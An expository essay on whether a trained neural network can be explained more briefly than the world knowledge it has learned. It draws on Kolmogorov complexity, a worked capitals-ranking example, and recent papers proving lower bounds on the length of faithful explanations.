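# Explaining how a neural network computes without restating everything it knows

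## Networks, explanations and how their length is counted

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers called weights. Programmers write the program, and a training procedure sets the weights. Interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies what a network has learned and how it computes its outputs.

A network trained on rich data learns a great many facts about the world. It seems that any full explanation of what the network does would have to repeat those facts, and so would be enormously long. Whether that is true, and whether it matters, depends on what counts as an explanation and how we measure its length.

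### What training produces

A network turns its input into a list of numbers and passes the list through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by its weights, adds up the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sums and passes the results on. In a language model, the input is a piece of text, and the output is a probability for every token (a word or a fragment of one) that could come next. The weights start out random, so the predictions are worthless at first. Training feeds the network passages from its training data, compares each prediction with the token that came next, and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more probable. After enough passages about American politics, the network gives "Obama" a high probability after "Barack", even though no programmer wrote that into it.

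Lillicrap and Kording (2019) point out in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?* that fewer than 100 lines of code define a network that can learn to recognise objects, while the trained network has millions of weights. Anyone who has those weights and knows the elementary operations has, in one sense, a complete description of the network and can compute any quantity inside it. Yet Lillicrap and Kording know of nobody who feels they understand how such a network tells a cat from a dog.

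Interpretability researchers want something more useful than the raw weights. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, distinguishes behavioural interpretability, which studies pairs of inputs and outputs without looking inside the network, from mechanistic interpretability, which examines the computation in between. Mechanistic research mostly studies features and circuits. A feature is a pattern in the network's internal numbers that accompanies a concept, such as the colour red, and that changes the output accordingly when a researcher strengthens or suppresses it. A circuit is a set of components and connections that together produce some behaviour. In the transformer, the design used in today's language models, attention modules carry information between positions in the text, while multi-layer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position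 separately and often retrieve stored facts.

Researchers disagree about how much of a network such work should cover. Barez and colleagues describe a pragmatic camp, which is content with partial findings that help make models safe, and an ambitious camp, which aims to reverse-engineer the whole model because a partial account could miss a hidden failure. The length of an explanation is a problem mainly for the ambitious camp. According to *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026), mechanistic researchers also do not yet share a formal definition of the "mechanistic description" they aim to produce.

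### Complete explanations and faithful ones

Suppose a network does only one task. It takes the names of two countries, X and Y, and outputs a yes or no answer to the question "Is the capital of X further north than the capital of Y?" It covers 200 countries, whose capitals all lie at different latitudes, and its answers are always correct.

An explanation of this network is complete if a reader can work out from it everything the network does on a stated set of inputs, here every pair of countries. Suzuki and Wang (2026) formalize this in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI* as a "completely faithful explanation". They fix in advance a program that reads explanations. A text qualifies if this program, given the text and any input, can calculate the AI system's output probabilities to any desired precision. The explanation's length is the number of characters in it. Fixing the program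 in advance rules out texts that only identify a system. Otherwise, one could number the systems at random and offer "system 17" as an explanation, which would tell the reader nothing about how the network behaves.

By this standard, the weights are already a complete explanation, and so is a printed table of all the answers, but neither is short. Suzuki and Wang treat shortness as necessary for human understanding, though not sufficient. They also address an apparent exception, text that is long but regular. A person could easily take in "01" written out a million times, but a one-line loop produces the same text, so it does have a short explanation.

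Experimenters mostly use a looser notion of completeness, which allows for degrees. One measure in the survey by Barez and colleagues is loss recovery, where "loss" means prediction error. The experimenter replaces a component's internal numbers with a reconstruction built from the explanation and measures how much worse the network performs. Suppose the loss is 2.0 in the original network, 5.0 with the component knocked out, and 2.3 with the reconstruction. The reconstruction recovers 2.7 of the 3.0 lost, or 90 per cent. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a theoretical treatment of deep learning, describes a test that instead overwrites everything the explanation leaves out with values drawn from some baseline and checks whether the behaviour survives. A pass holds only for the interventions tried, so a variable that looked dispensable may still matter on rare inputs.

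A complete explanation can also be unfaithful, meaning that it doesn't match what the network really does. Suppose one capitals network stores the latitude of every capital, looks up the two it needs and compares them, while another stores a table with the answer for every pair. Both give the same answers, so telling them apart requires examining their internal steps. The explanation "it looks up both latitudes and compares them", together with a list of latitudes, predicts both networks' answers perfectly, but it is false of the network with the table. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes behavioural faithfulness, where explanation and model produce the same outputs, from explanatory faithfulness, where the intermediate steps match as well.

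### Counting in bits

The description length of a thing is the number of bits (zeros and ones) needed to write it down in a fixed language. Naming one of 200 countries takes 8 bits, because 7 bits can distinguish only 128 things and 8 bits can distinguish 256.

A description can be far longer than it has to be, so theorists look at the shortest one. The Kolmogorov complexity of x, written K(x), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x and then stops. *Algorithmic Information Theory* (Grünwald and Vitányi, 2008) gives the example of a string of 10,000 ones. Written out, the string takes 10,000 bits, but a program that prints "1" 10,000 times needs only a short loop and about 14 bits for the number 10,000. A record of 10,000 tosses of a fair coin almost certainly has no such short program, because there are far fewer short programs than strings of that length. Fewer than 2^m programs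 are shorter than m bits, and each outputs at most one string, so fewer than one in a thousand strings of a given length have a program more than ten bits shorter than the string itself.

Conditional complexity, K(x|y), is the length of the shortest program that outputs x when given y as input. *Kolmogorov Complexity in perspective. Part I* (2010) includes the extreme case, K(x|x), which is close to zero however long x is, because one short program can copy any input to the output. The length of y is not counted, so a great deal depends on what may be supplied as y.

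The choice of programming language hardly matters for long strings, because a translator from one language to another has a fixed length, and this limits how much K(x) can differ between them. For short strings, that fixed length can be larger than K(x) itself, so Grünwald and Vitányi find little meaning in the statement that a particular string has complexity b. They also give the proof that no program can compute K(x) for every x. In practice, people estimate K(x) by compressing x and measuring the size of the compressed file.

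K(x) doesn't measure insight either. A post by a researcher at the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on mathematical methods for predicting what networks will do, gives two examples. A random string has a complexity about equal to its own length, yet "it's random" is everything important there is to know about it. AlphaZero, a powerful game-playing network that learned without a training set, has low Kolmogorov complexity because, in principle, a short program containing the rules of some board games and the learning algorithm, together with a random seed, fixes everything about it. But a person who ran the program would only get the weights back, and wouldn't learn how they determine its moves.

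### The capitals network in numbers

With 200 countries, the capitals network has 200 × 199 = 39,800 ordered pairs to compare. Each answer is one bit, so a list of the network's whole behaviour takes 39,800 bits. If Oslo is further north than Nairobi, then Nairobi is not further north than Oslo, so half the list can go. If Oslo is north of Rome and Rome is north of Nairobi, then Oslo must be north of Nairobi, so that pair needs no entry either. The answers depend only on the ranking of the capitals from north to south. There are 200! possible rankings (200 × 199 × 198 and so on down to 1), so specifying one takes log2(200!) bits, or about 1,245. As with coin tosses, hardly any rankings have a description much shorter than that. The example treats the real ranking as an arbitrary one, with no pattern that would shorten its description.

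The remaining part is the operation, "look up both latitudes and compare". Suppose this rule takes 200 bits to write down. With only the ranking, a reader can compare the capitals' places in it instead of their latitudes. The rule and ranking together take about 1,445 bits and let a reader recover all 39,800 answers, but a reader who already has the ranking needs only the 200 bits for the rule.

| What one writes down | Length in bits |
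|---|---|
| Every answer, one by one | 39,800 |
| The ranking of the capitals | about 1,245 |
| The rule and the ranking, which make a complete explanation | about 1,445 |
| The rule, with the ranking taken as given | 200 |

An approximate ranking saves fewer bits than one might hope, because its errors have to be corrected. Gauderis and colleagues add the length of an explanation to the length of the corrections that would bring it into line with the model. Suppose an explanation is wrong on 100 of the 19,900 pairs that remain once the mirror images are removed, which makes it right 99.5 per cent of the time. Naming one pair takes about 14 bits, so a plain list of the exceptions adds about 1,400 bits, nearly as many as the complete explanation needed. A more efficient encoding of the list would save perhaps a third of that.

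The ranking is part of the network's learned facts, meaning what it has learned about the world from its training data. Another learned fact is that "Obama" often follows "Barack". The rule describes the network's machinery, the operations by which it retrieves, combines and uses learned facts. Facts can change while the machinery stays the same. When Kazakhstan moved its capital from Almaty to Astana in 1997, about eight degrees further north, one entry in the ranking changed places, but the rule of looking up and comparing stayed the same. The network with the table of ready answers has almost no machinery, and it would need new answers for every country whose capital lies between the two latitudes.

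The description of the facts also grows with the number of cities, while the description of the machinery does not. If the network covered 2,000 cities instead of 200 capitals, the list of answers would take 3,998,000 bits and the ranking about 19,050, but the rule would still take 200. The figure of 200 is an assumption, but its exact value matters little, because the rule might take 150 or 500 bits in another language and still would not lengthen as cities were added.

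More than one of these figures could reasonably be taken as the length of an explanation of how the network works. The length argument holds that no complete explanation of a trained network can be shorter than the world knowledge the network has absorbed. It is based on the full 1,445 bits, of which 1,245 are geography. Someone who asked how the network gets from a question to an answer might be satisfied with the 200-bit rule alone. Either figure could also be compared with the much longer execution trace, which is the record of every step the network computes on every input considered.

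## The argument that a trained network is as complex as its world

Lillicrap and Kording introduce the length argument with two board games. Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, though writers of instruction books have long tried to produce one. Lillicrap and Kording expect the rules of good Go play to have a heavy tail, meaning that however many rules a player has learned, the missing ones would still improve their play a good deal. An abridged list would therefore produce a weak player.

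Their other example is balloons. Adults know that balloons are rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that a famous song mentions red ones. Nobody is born knowing this, and it doesn't follow from any general principle. People recognise roughly 30,000 categories of objects, and may know megabytes about each. A network that matched human performance would need similar knowledge. Lillicrap and Kording conclude that most of the information in a working network comes from the world, which is complicated and arguably not compressible. They think the same holds for brains.

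ImageNet is a benchmark in which networks sort photographs into 1,000 categories. Researchers have shrunk ImageNet networks in several ways, for instance by distillation, which trains a small network to imitate a large one. According to Lillicrap and Kording, these methods cannot readily produce a network with fewer than about 100,000 adjustable numbers, or 100 for each category. At 8 bits per number, that is about 800,000 bits, compared with 1,445 for the capitals network. They add that people cannot make sense of even the shrunken networks.

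### The premises

The argument has four premises:

1. Performing well at a rich task takes a great deal of information about the world.
2. Most of that information cannot be compressed.
3. A working description of the network, meaning one that could do the task in its place, must contain that information.
4. Understanding needs a compact description.

Premises 1 to 3 imply that every working description of a network is long. Together with premise 4, they imply that nobody can understand a network through such a description. It follows that nobody can understand the network at all only if an explanation has to be a working description, which Lillicrap and Kording mostly take for granted.

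Lillicrap and Kording hold the conclusion tentatively. They say researchers may one day find an "intermediate language" for describing trained networks, but it would have to let programmers write a strong Go player or image recogniser without training one. They also think that understanding such networks may be impossible, and suggest that people look for a proof.

### How much of the information resists compression

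Go is a poor example of premise 1 for the same reason that AlphaZero has low Kolmogorov complexity. A short program containing the rules could in principle find perfect play by working through every possible game. The program would never finish, since by Lillicrap and Kording's count there are more than 10^(10^48) games. A strong Go network stores the results of a long computation rather than facts about the outside world. Go suggests instead that a skill may have no short description that anyone could use in a reasonable time.

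The number of possible games is weak evidence even for that. In Nim, players take turns removing counters from heaps. With large enough heaps, Nim has more possible games than Go, yet a short rule finds a winning move whenever one exists.

The example of balloons fits the first two premises much better, because no principle would let anyone work out the colour of the balloons in a song. The amount of such knowledge is less certain. Lillicrap and Kording's estimates for each category of object range from "more than a few bytes" to "possibly megabytes". For 30,000 categories, that comes to 30 gigabytes at a megabyte each, or 300 kilobytes at ten bytes each. Even 300 kilobytes is far too long for anyone to take in as an explanation, so the argument holds despite the uncertainty.

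*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) equates structure with compressibility. A network uses such structure to generalise, that is, to handle inputs it never saw in training, so what it learns about grammar or arithmetic should compress well. Premise 2 concerns the rest of what it learns, the facts that nobody could predict from other facts.

The figure of 100,000 numbers doesn't settle how large that remainder is, because it reflects what compression methods had achieved by 2019. The shortest possible description is no longer than that, but it may be shorter. *Convolutional Neural Networks as a Model of the Visual System* (2020), which cites Lillicrap and Kording, predicts that more compact descriptions will be found. It cites a training method that produces networks with a fraction of the usual weights but the same performance, and a finding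 that one can guess as many as 95 per cent of a network's weights from the other 5 per cent. These results show that weights are a wasteful way of storing what a network knows, which Lillicrap and Kording could accept. Five per cent of 60 million weights is still three million, thirty times their figure.

The same paper asks whether a description of vision must include the whole ImageNet dataset, or whether "sufficient statistics" would do. A sufficient statistic is a summary that keeps everything in the data that matters for the task. Such a summary could be much shorter than the photographs, but it would still contain a lot of information, because the task requires a lot according to premise 2.

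### Whether an explanation must be able to do the task

Premise 3 is close to true by definition. If a description can stand in for the network, anyone can get all the network's answers from it, so it must contain all the information in those answers. It is less clear why an explanation should be able to stand in for the network.

Physicists cannot describe a gas atom by atom, but they can explain it with a few variables, such as temperature and pressure, that are enough to predict and control it. Many neuroscientists hope for a similar mid-level description of the brain. Lillicrap and Kording reply that the atoms of a gas are interchangeable and have little memory, whereas each brain cell may be unique and have a memory that goes back to the animal's birth. They accept that a rough mid-level model could be useful, for example in predicting eye movements, but they argue that no compact model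 could do what the brain does in an environment that has no compact description.

This reply is convincing for individual facts. Temperature is an average over atoms, and the corresponding average for the capitals network would be something like the share of questions it gets right, which can't be used to work out where Astana is. But temperature and pressure can't be used to work out the position of a single atom either, and physicists still count the gas laws as an explanation. The analogy therefore doesn't refute premise 3, but it is evidence against the further assumption that an explanation must be a working description.

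In the paired papers *Explanatory models in neuroscience*, Cao and Yamins (2021) defend a version of that assumption. They require a model of the brain to be "runnable", meaning that it captures enough of the causes to reproduce the behaviour in question. Every model leaves something out, and running it helps to show that the remaining parts are enough to produce the behaviour. Their evidence comes from the inferior temporal cortex, a late stage of visual processing. Networks trained to recognise objects predict the responses of neurons there better than "ideal observer" models do. An ideal observer is given the correct category of each object, so it solves the task perfectly, but it cannot work out the category from an image.

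But a model can be runnable without explaining the system it models. Cao and Yamins describe a seven-layer network that other researchers fitted to a detailed simulation of a single brain cell. It reproduces the cell's inputs and outputs well, but its layers and weights correspond to nothing in the cell. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) similarly argues that a complete mathematical description of a language model, like the full list of its weights, would on its own be useless for explaining what the model does in a specific context.

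An explanation also doesn't always have to be a model that can be run. Chirimuuta, in *Prediction versus Understanding in Computationally Enhanced Neuroscience*, argues that the understanding a model gives trades off against its predictive accuracy. If so, the model that performs a task best may give the least understanding of it. *Deep Learning for Cognitive Neuroscience* (2019) reports a case where a very short explanation seems to succeed. Gonçalves and Welchman trained a network to judge the relative depth of objects from pairs of images, one for each eye. This requires matching points in the two images that come from the same point on an object. By tracing the strength and sign of the network's weights, they found that it mainly uses negative weights to suppress false matches, rather than positive weights to find true ones.

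That sentence tells a reader something important about how the network works, though nobody could use it to judge depth. The task is also easier to explain briefly than many others, since matching two views of a scene probably depends more on geometry than on facts about particular objects. Lillicrap and Kording already accept that short models exist where the world is simple, as with the reflex that keeps the eyes steady when the head turns.

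How much an explanation must contain depends on its purpose. The 200-bit rule would not reveal that the capitals network had wrongly stored Oslo as lying south of Rome. The ambitious camp wants to catch failures like this, so its members find it hard to give up the assumption that an explanation must be a working description. Someone who only wants to know how the network uses its facts has little reason to accept that assumption.

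### Whether understanding must be compact

Lillicrap and Kording base premise 4 on their own experience. So far, they have not felt that they understood anything without a compact description of it. They allow that people or other intelligent beings may find ways to reason about systems that have no compact description.

The mathematician Gregory Chaitin makes the stronger claim that "comprehension is compression", and Wilkenfeld's *Understanding as Compression* defends a version of it in philosophy. On this account, one person understands a thing better than another to the extent that they can generate more useful information about it from a smaller accurate representation. Wilkenfeld describes a fellow student who memorised a long logic proof word for word and would have been lost if he had forgotten one step. An experienced logician remembers the idea of the proof and the rules of the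 system, and works out the rest from them.

Wilkenfeld also argues that a person's understanding of a very complicated thing has to be simpler than the thing itself. Understanding is a state of the person's mind, so it has to fit there even if the thing is too complicated to fit.

This supports premise 4 but not the argument as a whole. The person only has to generate the kind of information that is useful in the context, which may be much less than the network could output. Wilkenfeld also discusses scientists who rely on computers for exact results. They still understand their subject because they know what kind of result to expect and how to obtain it, whereas someone who knows only which button to press doesn't understand much.

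In *Why We Care About Understanding*, Queloz and Beckmann (2026) reject the claim that understanding and compression are the same thing. The astronomer Tycho Brahe spent two decades recording the positions of the planets, and Johannes Kepler used regularities in their motion to condense the records into three laws. A stenographer could also have shortened the records by copying them in shorthand, but this would have used only regularities in the notation and would not have helped anyone predict where Venus would be next month.

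Queloz and Beckmann hold that understanding something means having a mental model of how its parts are related. Such a model lets one predict facts instead of storing them separately. Compression is therefore a consequence of understanding, or its "representational shadow".

They express this with a formula from information theory. Let D be the data, M a model, L(M) the length of the model in bits, and L(D|M) the length of whatever one still has to write down about the data once one has the model. The model compresses the data if

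L(M) + L(D|M) < L(D).

In the capitals network, D is the list of answers, M is the rule, and the ranking is what remains to be written down. The rule compresses the data very well, even though most of the sum is geography. Similarly, an astronomer who knows Kepler's laws still has to look up the size and shape of each planet's orbit. People don't usually take this to mean that the astronomer fails to understand planetary motion.

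This suggests a weaker reading of premise 4, in which the model has to be compact but the list of leftover facts can be any length. Queloz and Beckmann do count understanding as deeper when the model predicts more, so a long list can be a sign of a missed pattern, unless the facts really are arbitrary.

A shorter model can also be worse. Logicians can build all the connectives, such as "and", "or" and "not", from a single one, the Sheffer stroke, where A↑B means "not both A and B". In 1917, Jean Nicod showed that one axiom written with this stroke is enough for the whole of propositional logic. This makes the model very small, but the statements written in it tend to be longer. "A or B", for example, becomes (A↑A)↑(B↑B). Queloz and Beckmann conclude that, for everyday reasoning, these longer statements outweigh the benefit of having a single axiom, although Nicod's axiom is a real discovery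 for anyone who studies logic itself. The shrunken ImageNet networks may be similar, since researchers made them much smaller without making them any easier to understand.

Queloz and Beckmann argue that human understanding is compact partly because memory is limited and partly for social reasons: people have to show others quickly that they understand something, in order to earn trust, and they have to be able to teach it. Systems without these pressures can predict well using a model too complex to communicate, which Queloz and Beckmann call "opaque understanding". They put many of today's neural networks in this category, along with large climate models. Human understanding isn't always easy to state either. A chess grandmaster can grasp a position without being able to say everything that goes into the judgement, and the same is presumably true of the Go masters whose books disappoint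 their readers.

So understanding doesn't always have to be compact. But interpretability researchers have to check one another's explanations and pass them on. For that purpose, premise 4 is still plausible as a claim about the model, though not about the leftover facts.

Cao and Yamins also challenge the premise. They think a system can be intelligible without a short formula, though they agree that a trained network may not have one, since repeated optimisation tends to produce complicated things. People can study the system with tools that answer their questions, or they can ask why it has the form it does. The early visual area V1, for instance, contains cells that respond to edges, and a short equation describes their responses fairly well. A deep network trained to recognise objects predicts those responses better, although nobody has a short equation for the network. It also suggests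 that the cells respond as they do because V1 has to supply the later stages with what they need to recognise objects.

Such an explanation works only if the task leaves few alternatives. Cao and Yamins call one task harder than another if every solution to the first also solves the second. Harder tasks then have fewer solutions, and any two solutions are more likely to resemble each other. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) proves a version of this for networks with no more units than they need for a sufficiently hard task. If a linear transformation and a shift can turn one such network's final layer into another's, their earlier layers must match too, down to the individual units.

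Once a hard task has been described, describing the network adds little length. But the task must be described too, and for an image recogniser that includes a great deal about what objects look like. People can use this kind of explanation to understand why a network detects edges, but not to predict how it will classify a particular photograph. Cao and Yamins also warn that it fails where a task has many different solutions and historical accident determined which one exists.

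### Which premise each response denies

Most critics of the length argument accept that a capable network needs a great deal of information about the world and that much of this information is hard to compress, but they dispute the conclusion drawn from these premises.

Some researchers explain the learning process, general principles or a few selected behaviours instead of the whole trained network. They deny that an explanation has to be a working description of everything the network does. Lillicrap and Kording themselves take this approach, since they propose to study learning rules. *Do DNNs explain the visual system?* includes them, along with Cao and Yamins, among those who can accept an incomplete explanation.

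Others deny premise 4, that understanding needs a compact description. They accept a long explanation, provided it is shorter than the execution trace.

Two further responses reject premise 3, that a working description must itself contain the information. A relative explanation describes the machinery and takes the learned facts as given, so it works only with those facts, and its length does not include theirs. A querying explanation gets the facts by calling the model, or a part of it, whenever it needs them.

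## What has been proved about the length of complete explanations

Premise 3 of the length argument is that a description able to do the network's task must contain the information the task requires. This can be proved given a definition of "explanation" and a way to measure its length. Several papers from 2025 and 2026 prove versions of it, but none of them proves premise 2, that the information the world supplies is hard to compress.

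### From an explanation to a code for the answers

Suzuki and Wang's proof turns a complete explanation into a compressed description of the correct answers. Let x be a question, y its correct answer, and Q(y|x) the probability the network gives to y. Let e be a complete explanation of the network, and |e| its length in bits.

1. By definition, a fixed program can calculate the network's probabilities from e. Anyone who has e and x can therefore work out Q for every possible answer.
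2. These probabilities provide a code for the answers. Divide the line from 0 to 1 into segments, one for each possible answer, and make each segment as long as the answer's probability. The code for an answer is a binary fraction that picks out a point in its segment. A long segment needs few digits and a short one needs many. The code for y takes about −log2 Q(y|x) bits, with at most four to spare, so an answer with a probability of one half takes about 1 bit and an answer with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes about 10.
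3. A decoding program that has e and x can draw the same segments, find the one that contains the fraction, and output y.
4. The decoding program, the explanation and the code therefore make up a program that outputs y when given x. This program cannot be shorter than K(y|x), the length of the shortest one.

It follows that

|e| − log2 Q(y|x) ≥ K(y|x) − small terms.

The small terms are a constant, which covers the decoding program and the program that reads explanations, and about 2 log2 |e| bits to mark where the explanation ends and the code begins. Suzuki and Wang's version of Kolmogorov complexity differs from K only by terms of similar size.

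The last step is to average over the questions and answers that the network meets in use. With E for the average,

E|e| + E[−log2 Q(Y|X)] ≥ E[K(Y|X)] − small terms.

The second term on the left is the network's loss, measured in bits. It is small when the network gives high probabilities to correct answers. If the right-hand side is large and the loss is small, the explanation has to be long.

Suzuki and Wang conclude that four conditions cannot all hold:

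1. The environment is complex, meaning that E[K(Y|X)] is large.
2. The AI performs well.
3. People can interpret the explanation, which requires it to be short.
4. The explanation is completely faithful.

In a talk on the paper, Suzuki and Wang give easy cases where three of the conditions hold and one fails. A chatbot that answers every question with "I am an AI" has a short and faithful explanation, but it performs badly. A program that repeats whatever the user types does its job perfectly and is easy to explain, but its environment is simple. The source code and weights of a good chatbot explain it faithfully, but nobody can interpret them.

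Suzuki and Wang compare the size of networks with how much people can memorise or read, to show that an interpretation must be short. The record for memorising pi is 70,000 digits, or at most 233,000 bits. Someone who read English at a normal speed, day and night, would read about 4 billion bits in a year. A model with 7 billion weights, which is small by current standards, takes up 28 billion bits even when each weight is rounded to 4 bits. They would give up complete faithfulness and explain only the parts of an AI's behaviour that matter for its use.

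### How strong the inequality is

The inequality is weaker than it looks because it covers only one question and one answer at a time. A program can always print y directly, so K(y|x) is never much larger than the length of y. The capitals network only answers yes or no, so K(y|x) is at most about 1 bit, plus a constant. Averaging 39,800 such values doesn't help, because the average has the same limit. Applied to single answers, the theorem therefore requires an explanation of only about one bit, and the small terms in the inequality cancel that requirement.

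Suzuki and Wang state the theorem for explanations of how the network answers a single question, then extend it to explanations of the whole network. An explanation of the whole network also covers each question, so it must be at least as long as the explanation for any one of them, up to a constant. The resulting bound is as large as the largest bound for a single question. Suzuki and Wang don't add the bounds together or otherwise combine many answers.

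Their definitions allow it. They accept any output that a computer can write down, and they suggest adding a network's internal states to its output to explain those too. Similarly, one can treat the list of all 39,800 questions as a single input and the list of all the answers as a single output. K(y|x) is then about 1,245 bits, the length of the ranking. The network is always right, so Q(y|x) is 1 and the code for the answers takes almost no space. The explanation must therefore be at least about 1,245 bits long, minus the small terms.

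For such a small network, the small terms could still reduce the bound to zero, since a decoding program might take thousands of bits. But these terms hardly grow as the network learns more, while the bound rises to 19,050 bits with 2,000 cities. For a network that has learned megabytes of facts, the small terms are negligible.

The result also depends on how the questions are asked. If a network could answer "List the capitals from north to south", one correct answer would contain the whole ranking, and the original inequality would give 1,245 bits without any combining. A language model's separate facts contribute in the same way as the yes-or-no answers. Spelling out "Obama" without any knowledge of American politics takes about 24 bits, at 4.7 bits for each of five letters. If the network gives the name a probability of 90 per cent after "Barack", encoding it takes only 0.15 bits. The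 explanation has to account for the difference. Over a large collection of texts that draw on unrelated facts, these differences add up, while the constant counts only once.

The inequality can also give a bound well below the true length, because it counts only the information needed to perform as well as the network does, and the network may contain more. Suppose a network gives the correct answer a probability of 99 per cent for each of the 19,900 pairs left after removing mirror images. Its loss over all the pairs is about 289 bits, and the bound falls from 1,245 bits to 956. At 95 per cent the loss is about 1,473 bits, more than the ranking itself, so the inequality no longer sets a minimum length. But a complete explanation of this network still shows which answer it favours for each pair. Those answers determine the ranking, so the explanation still needs about 1,245 bits.

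### What kind of complexity counts

Explanations can be short even when the world is complicated. For example, if the correct output is always the record of 1,000 fresh coin tosses, K(y|x) is almost always close to 1,000 bits. But no network can predict the tosses, so any network's loss is at least about 1,000 bits too. The two cancel, and "it gives heads and tails equal probability" is a short and complete explanation of the best possible network.

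Information makes the explanation longer only if learning it lowers the network's loss. This is why Suzuki and Wang use Kolmogorov complexity instead of entropy, the usual measure of information in communication. Entropy measures how uncertain an answer is to someone who knows all the true probabilities. The average loss can never be lower than the entropy, so if entropy replaced E[K(Y|X)] in the inequality, the loss alone would satisfy it and the explanation could have any length. Suzuki and Wang show how much the two measures can differ with an environment that has one question and one answer, a long string with no pattern. The entropy is zero because the answer is always the same, but the complexity can be arbitrarily large. Learned facts are similar. Someone who has looked up the latitude of Oslo is no longer uncertain about it, but could not have worked it out from anything simpler.

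The length of the shortest description of the environment's true probabilities also fails as a lower bound on the length of a good network's explanation. The bound holds for a network that reproduces those probabilities exactly, but Suzuki and Wang show that it can fail for one that comes extremely close. They start with a simple distribution over infinitely many possible outputs and shift a tiny amount of probability from one output to another that has an enormously long description. An exact description of the new distribution could be used to find the output that gained probability, so it must be enormously long too. But a network that used the original distribution would do almost as well, so an environment can be very complex in ways that make almost no difference to the task.

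Whether real environments are complex enough for the four conditions to conflict is an empirical question. Suzuki and Wang see little hope of calculating the average of K(y|x) for a real environment. They acknowledge that if someone wrote a short program that produced correct answers, the environment would be simple and the conditions would no longer conflict. They doubt this will happen, because programs did not generate text well until large language models arrived. That is reasonable evidence that language is complex, but like Lillicrap and Kording's evidence about balloons, it rests on failed attempts to find something shorter.

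### What a stand-alone explanation has to include

*Verifiable Explanations Cannot Be Much Smaller Than the Behavior They Explain*, a 2026 paper at the machine learning conference ICML, represents a network's whole behaviour as a finite list of inputs and their outputs. An explanation must accept these inputs, produce the outputs, and let a reader verify it without access to the original model. The paper proves that every exact explanation of this kind can be converted into a program that simulates the listed behaviour. Apart from constant overheads, the explanation therefore can't be much shorter than the shortest program with the same behaviour.

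Like premise 3 itself, this is close to being true by definition. The paper is more useful for its list of what researchers tend to leave out when they measure an explanation. The full package includes:

- decoders, and adapters that translate inputs and outputs into the explanation's terms;
- a selector, which determines the inputs to which the explanation applies;
- corrections for the cases where the explanation disagrees with the model;
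- a certificate that allows someone to check the result.

A selector can take many bits to state. Suppose an explanation of the capitals network covers only 45 European countries. Ranking their capitals takes about 186 bits instead of 1,245, but a reader who doesn't already know which countries are in Europe also needs a list of them, and picking 45 countries out of 200 takes about 150 bits. If the explanation instead covered countries whose names begin with S, the selector would be one short sentence. Local explanations save space only when the selector is simple, and approximate ones only when the set of disagreements is simple. The 100 exceptions to the approximate ranking, for example, are not a simple set, and listing them took about 1,400 bits.

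In experiments on a variety of models, the full package was much longer than the visible explanation. The paper recommends that researchers report the full package. Its theorem does not apply to explanations that are allowed to call the original model during use.

Work on circuits has found a similar difficulty. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) found that some circuits matched the model on all the data used to extract them but failed on one input outside that data. Exact agreement sometimes required keeping nearly all of the model's connections, so the circuit no longer simplified the model. For GPT-2, an early language model from OpenAI, direct encodings of the circuits were too complicated to verify. The method that worked first changed the network by removing a step that rescales its internal numbers and replacing the remaining attention with a restricted kind of program, then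 adjusted the result until its behaviour was exact. The verified object was therefore partly a new construction, built so that a solver could check it.

### Allowing some error

*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) studies how much shorter an explanation can be if it is allowed to be wrong. The model is a function f, and an explanation is another function g with the same kinds of input and output. Rao counts g as interpretable if K(g) is at most some limit k, which represents how much a person can take in.

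An explanation with no errors must be as complex as the model. If an explanation g agreed with the model f on every input, the shortest program for g would also compute f, so the complexity K(g) could not be smaller than K(f). Most functions have no short program, for the same reason that most records of coin tosses have none. There are 2^39,800 functions that give yes-or-no answers to 39,800 questions, and fewer than 2^201 of them have a complexity of 200 bits or less.

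Rao then allows an error δ and asks how complex an explanation must be to achieve it. An explanation of the capitals network can save space by placing the capitals in bands of latitude instead of ranking them. Suppose each band contains the same number of capitals, and the explanation guesses whenever both capitals are in the same band.

| What the explanation records about each capital | Bits for the facts | Pairs it gets right, on average |
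|---|---|---|
| Northern or southern half | about 196 | 75 per cent |
| One of ten bands | about 635 | 95 per cent |
| Its exact place in the ranking | about 1,245 | 100 per cent |

Half the facts are enough to get 95 per cent of the pairs right. But if the explanation must also list its errors, as a stand-alone exact explanation must, it is no shorter than stating all the facts. An explanation that doesn't list its errors can be much shorter, but its reader knows only that the errors fall within a band, not which answers in that band are wrong.

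For some models, a complete explanation is only a little shorter than a full restatement of the model. Rao considers functions whose output changes no faster than a fixed rate as the input changes. The complexity of explaining them grows exponentially with the number of input variables, but only polynomially as the permitted error shrinks. Dividing the range of each variable into ten steps gives 100 combinations to describe for two variables and 10^20 for twenty. Rao also shows that an explanation restricted to a region of inputs can be much simpler than one for the whole function.

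Rao concludes that no regulation can secure unrestricted AI capabilities, explanations that people can interpret, and negligible error all at once. This holds only if an explanation must be able to replace the model, and a regulator may not need an explanation that can do that.

Many tools for explaining AI systems do not try to describe the whole model. A local post-hoc explanation concerns a single decision by a trained model, such as rejecting one applicant for a loan. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, study how much such an explanation reveals. They consider models that work on tables of numbers, and assume that the recipient already knows what class of functions the model belongs to and learns the decision before the explanation. They call the explanation informative if it reduces the complexity of the set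 of functions that the model could still be. They measure this by Rademacher complexity, which is high if the functions in the set can fit almost any random labelling of the data. An explanation that rules out some functions but leaves the remaining set just as flexible is not informative.

A gradient, one common kind of explanation, lists how the output would respond to a tiny change in each input. From it, the applicant might learn that a slightly higher income would have raised their score. If the recipient knows only that the function has a gradient everywhere, this explanation is not informative, because the function could bend sharply just beyond that point. The same is true of counterfactual explanations, which describe a change that would have altered the decision. Two other popular methods, SHAP and anchors, are not informative about decision trees, which reach a result through a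 series of yes-or-no tests. SHAP gives each input a share of the credit for the result, and anchors are conditions under which the result stays the same.

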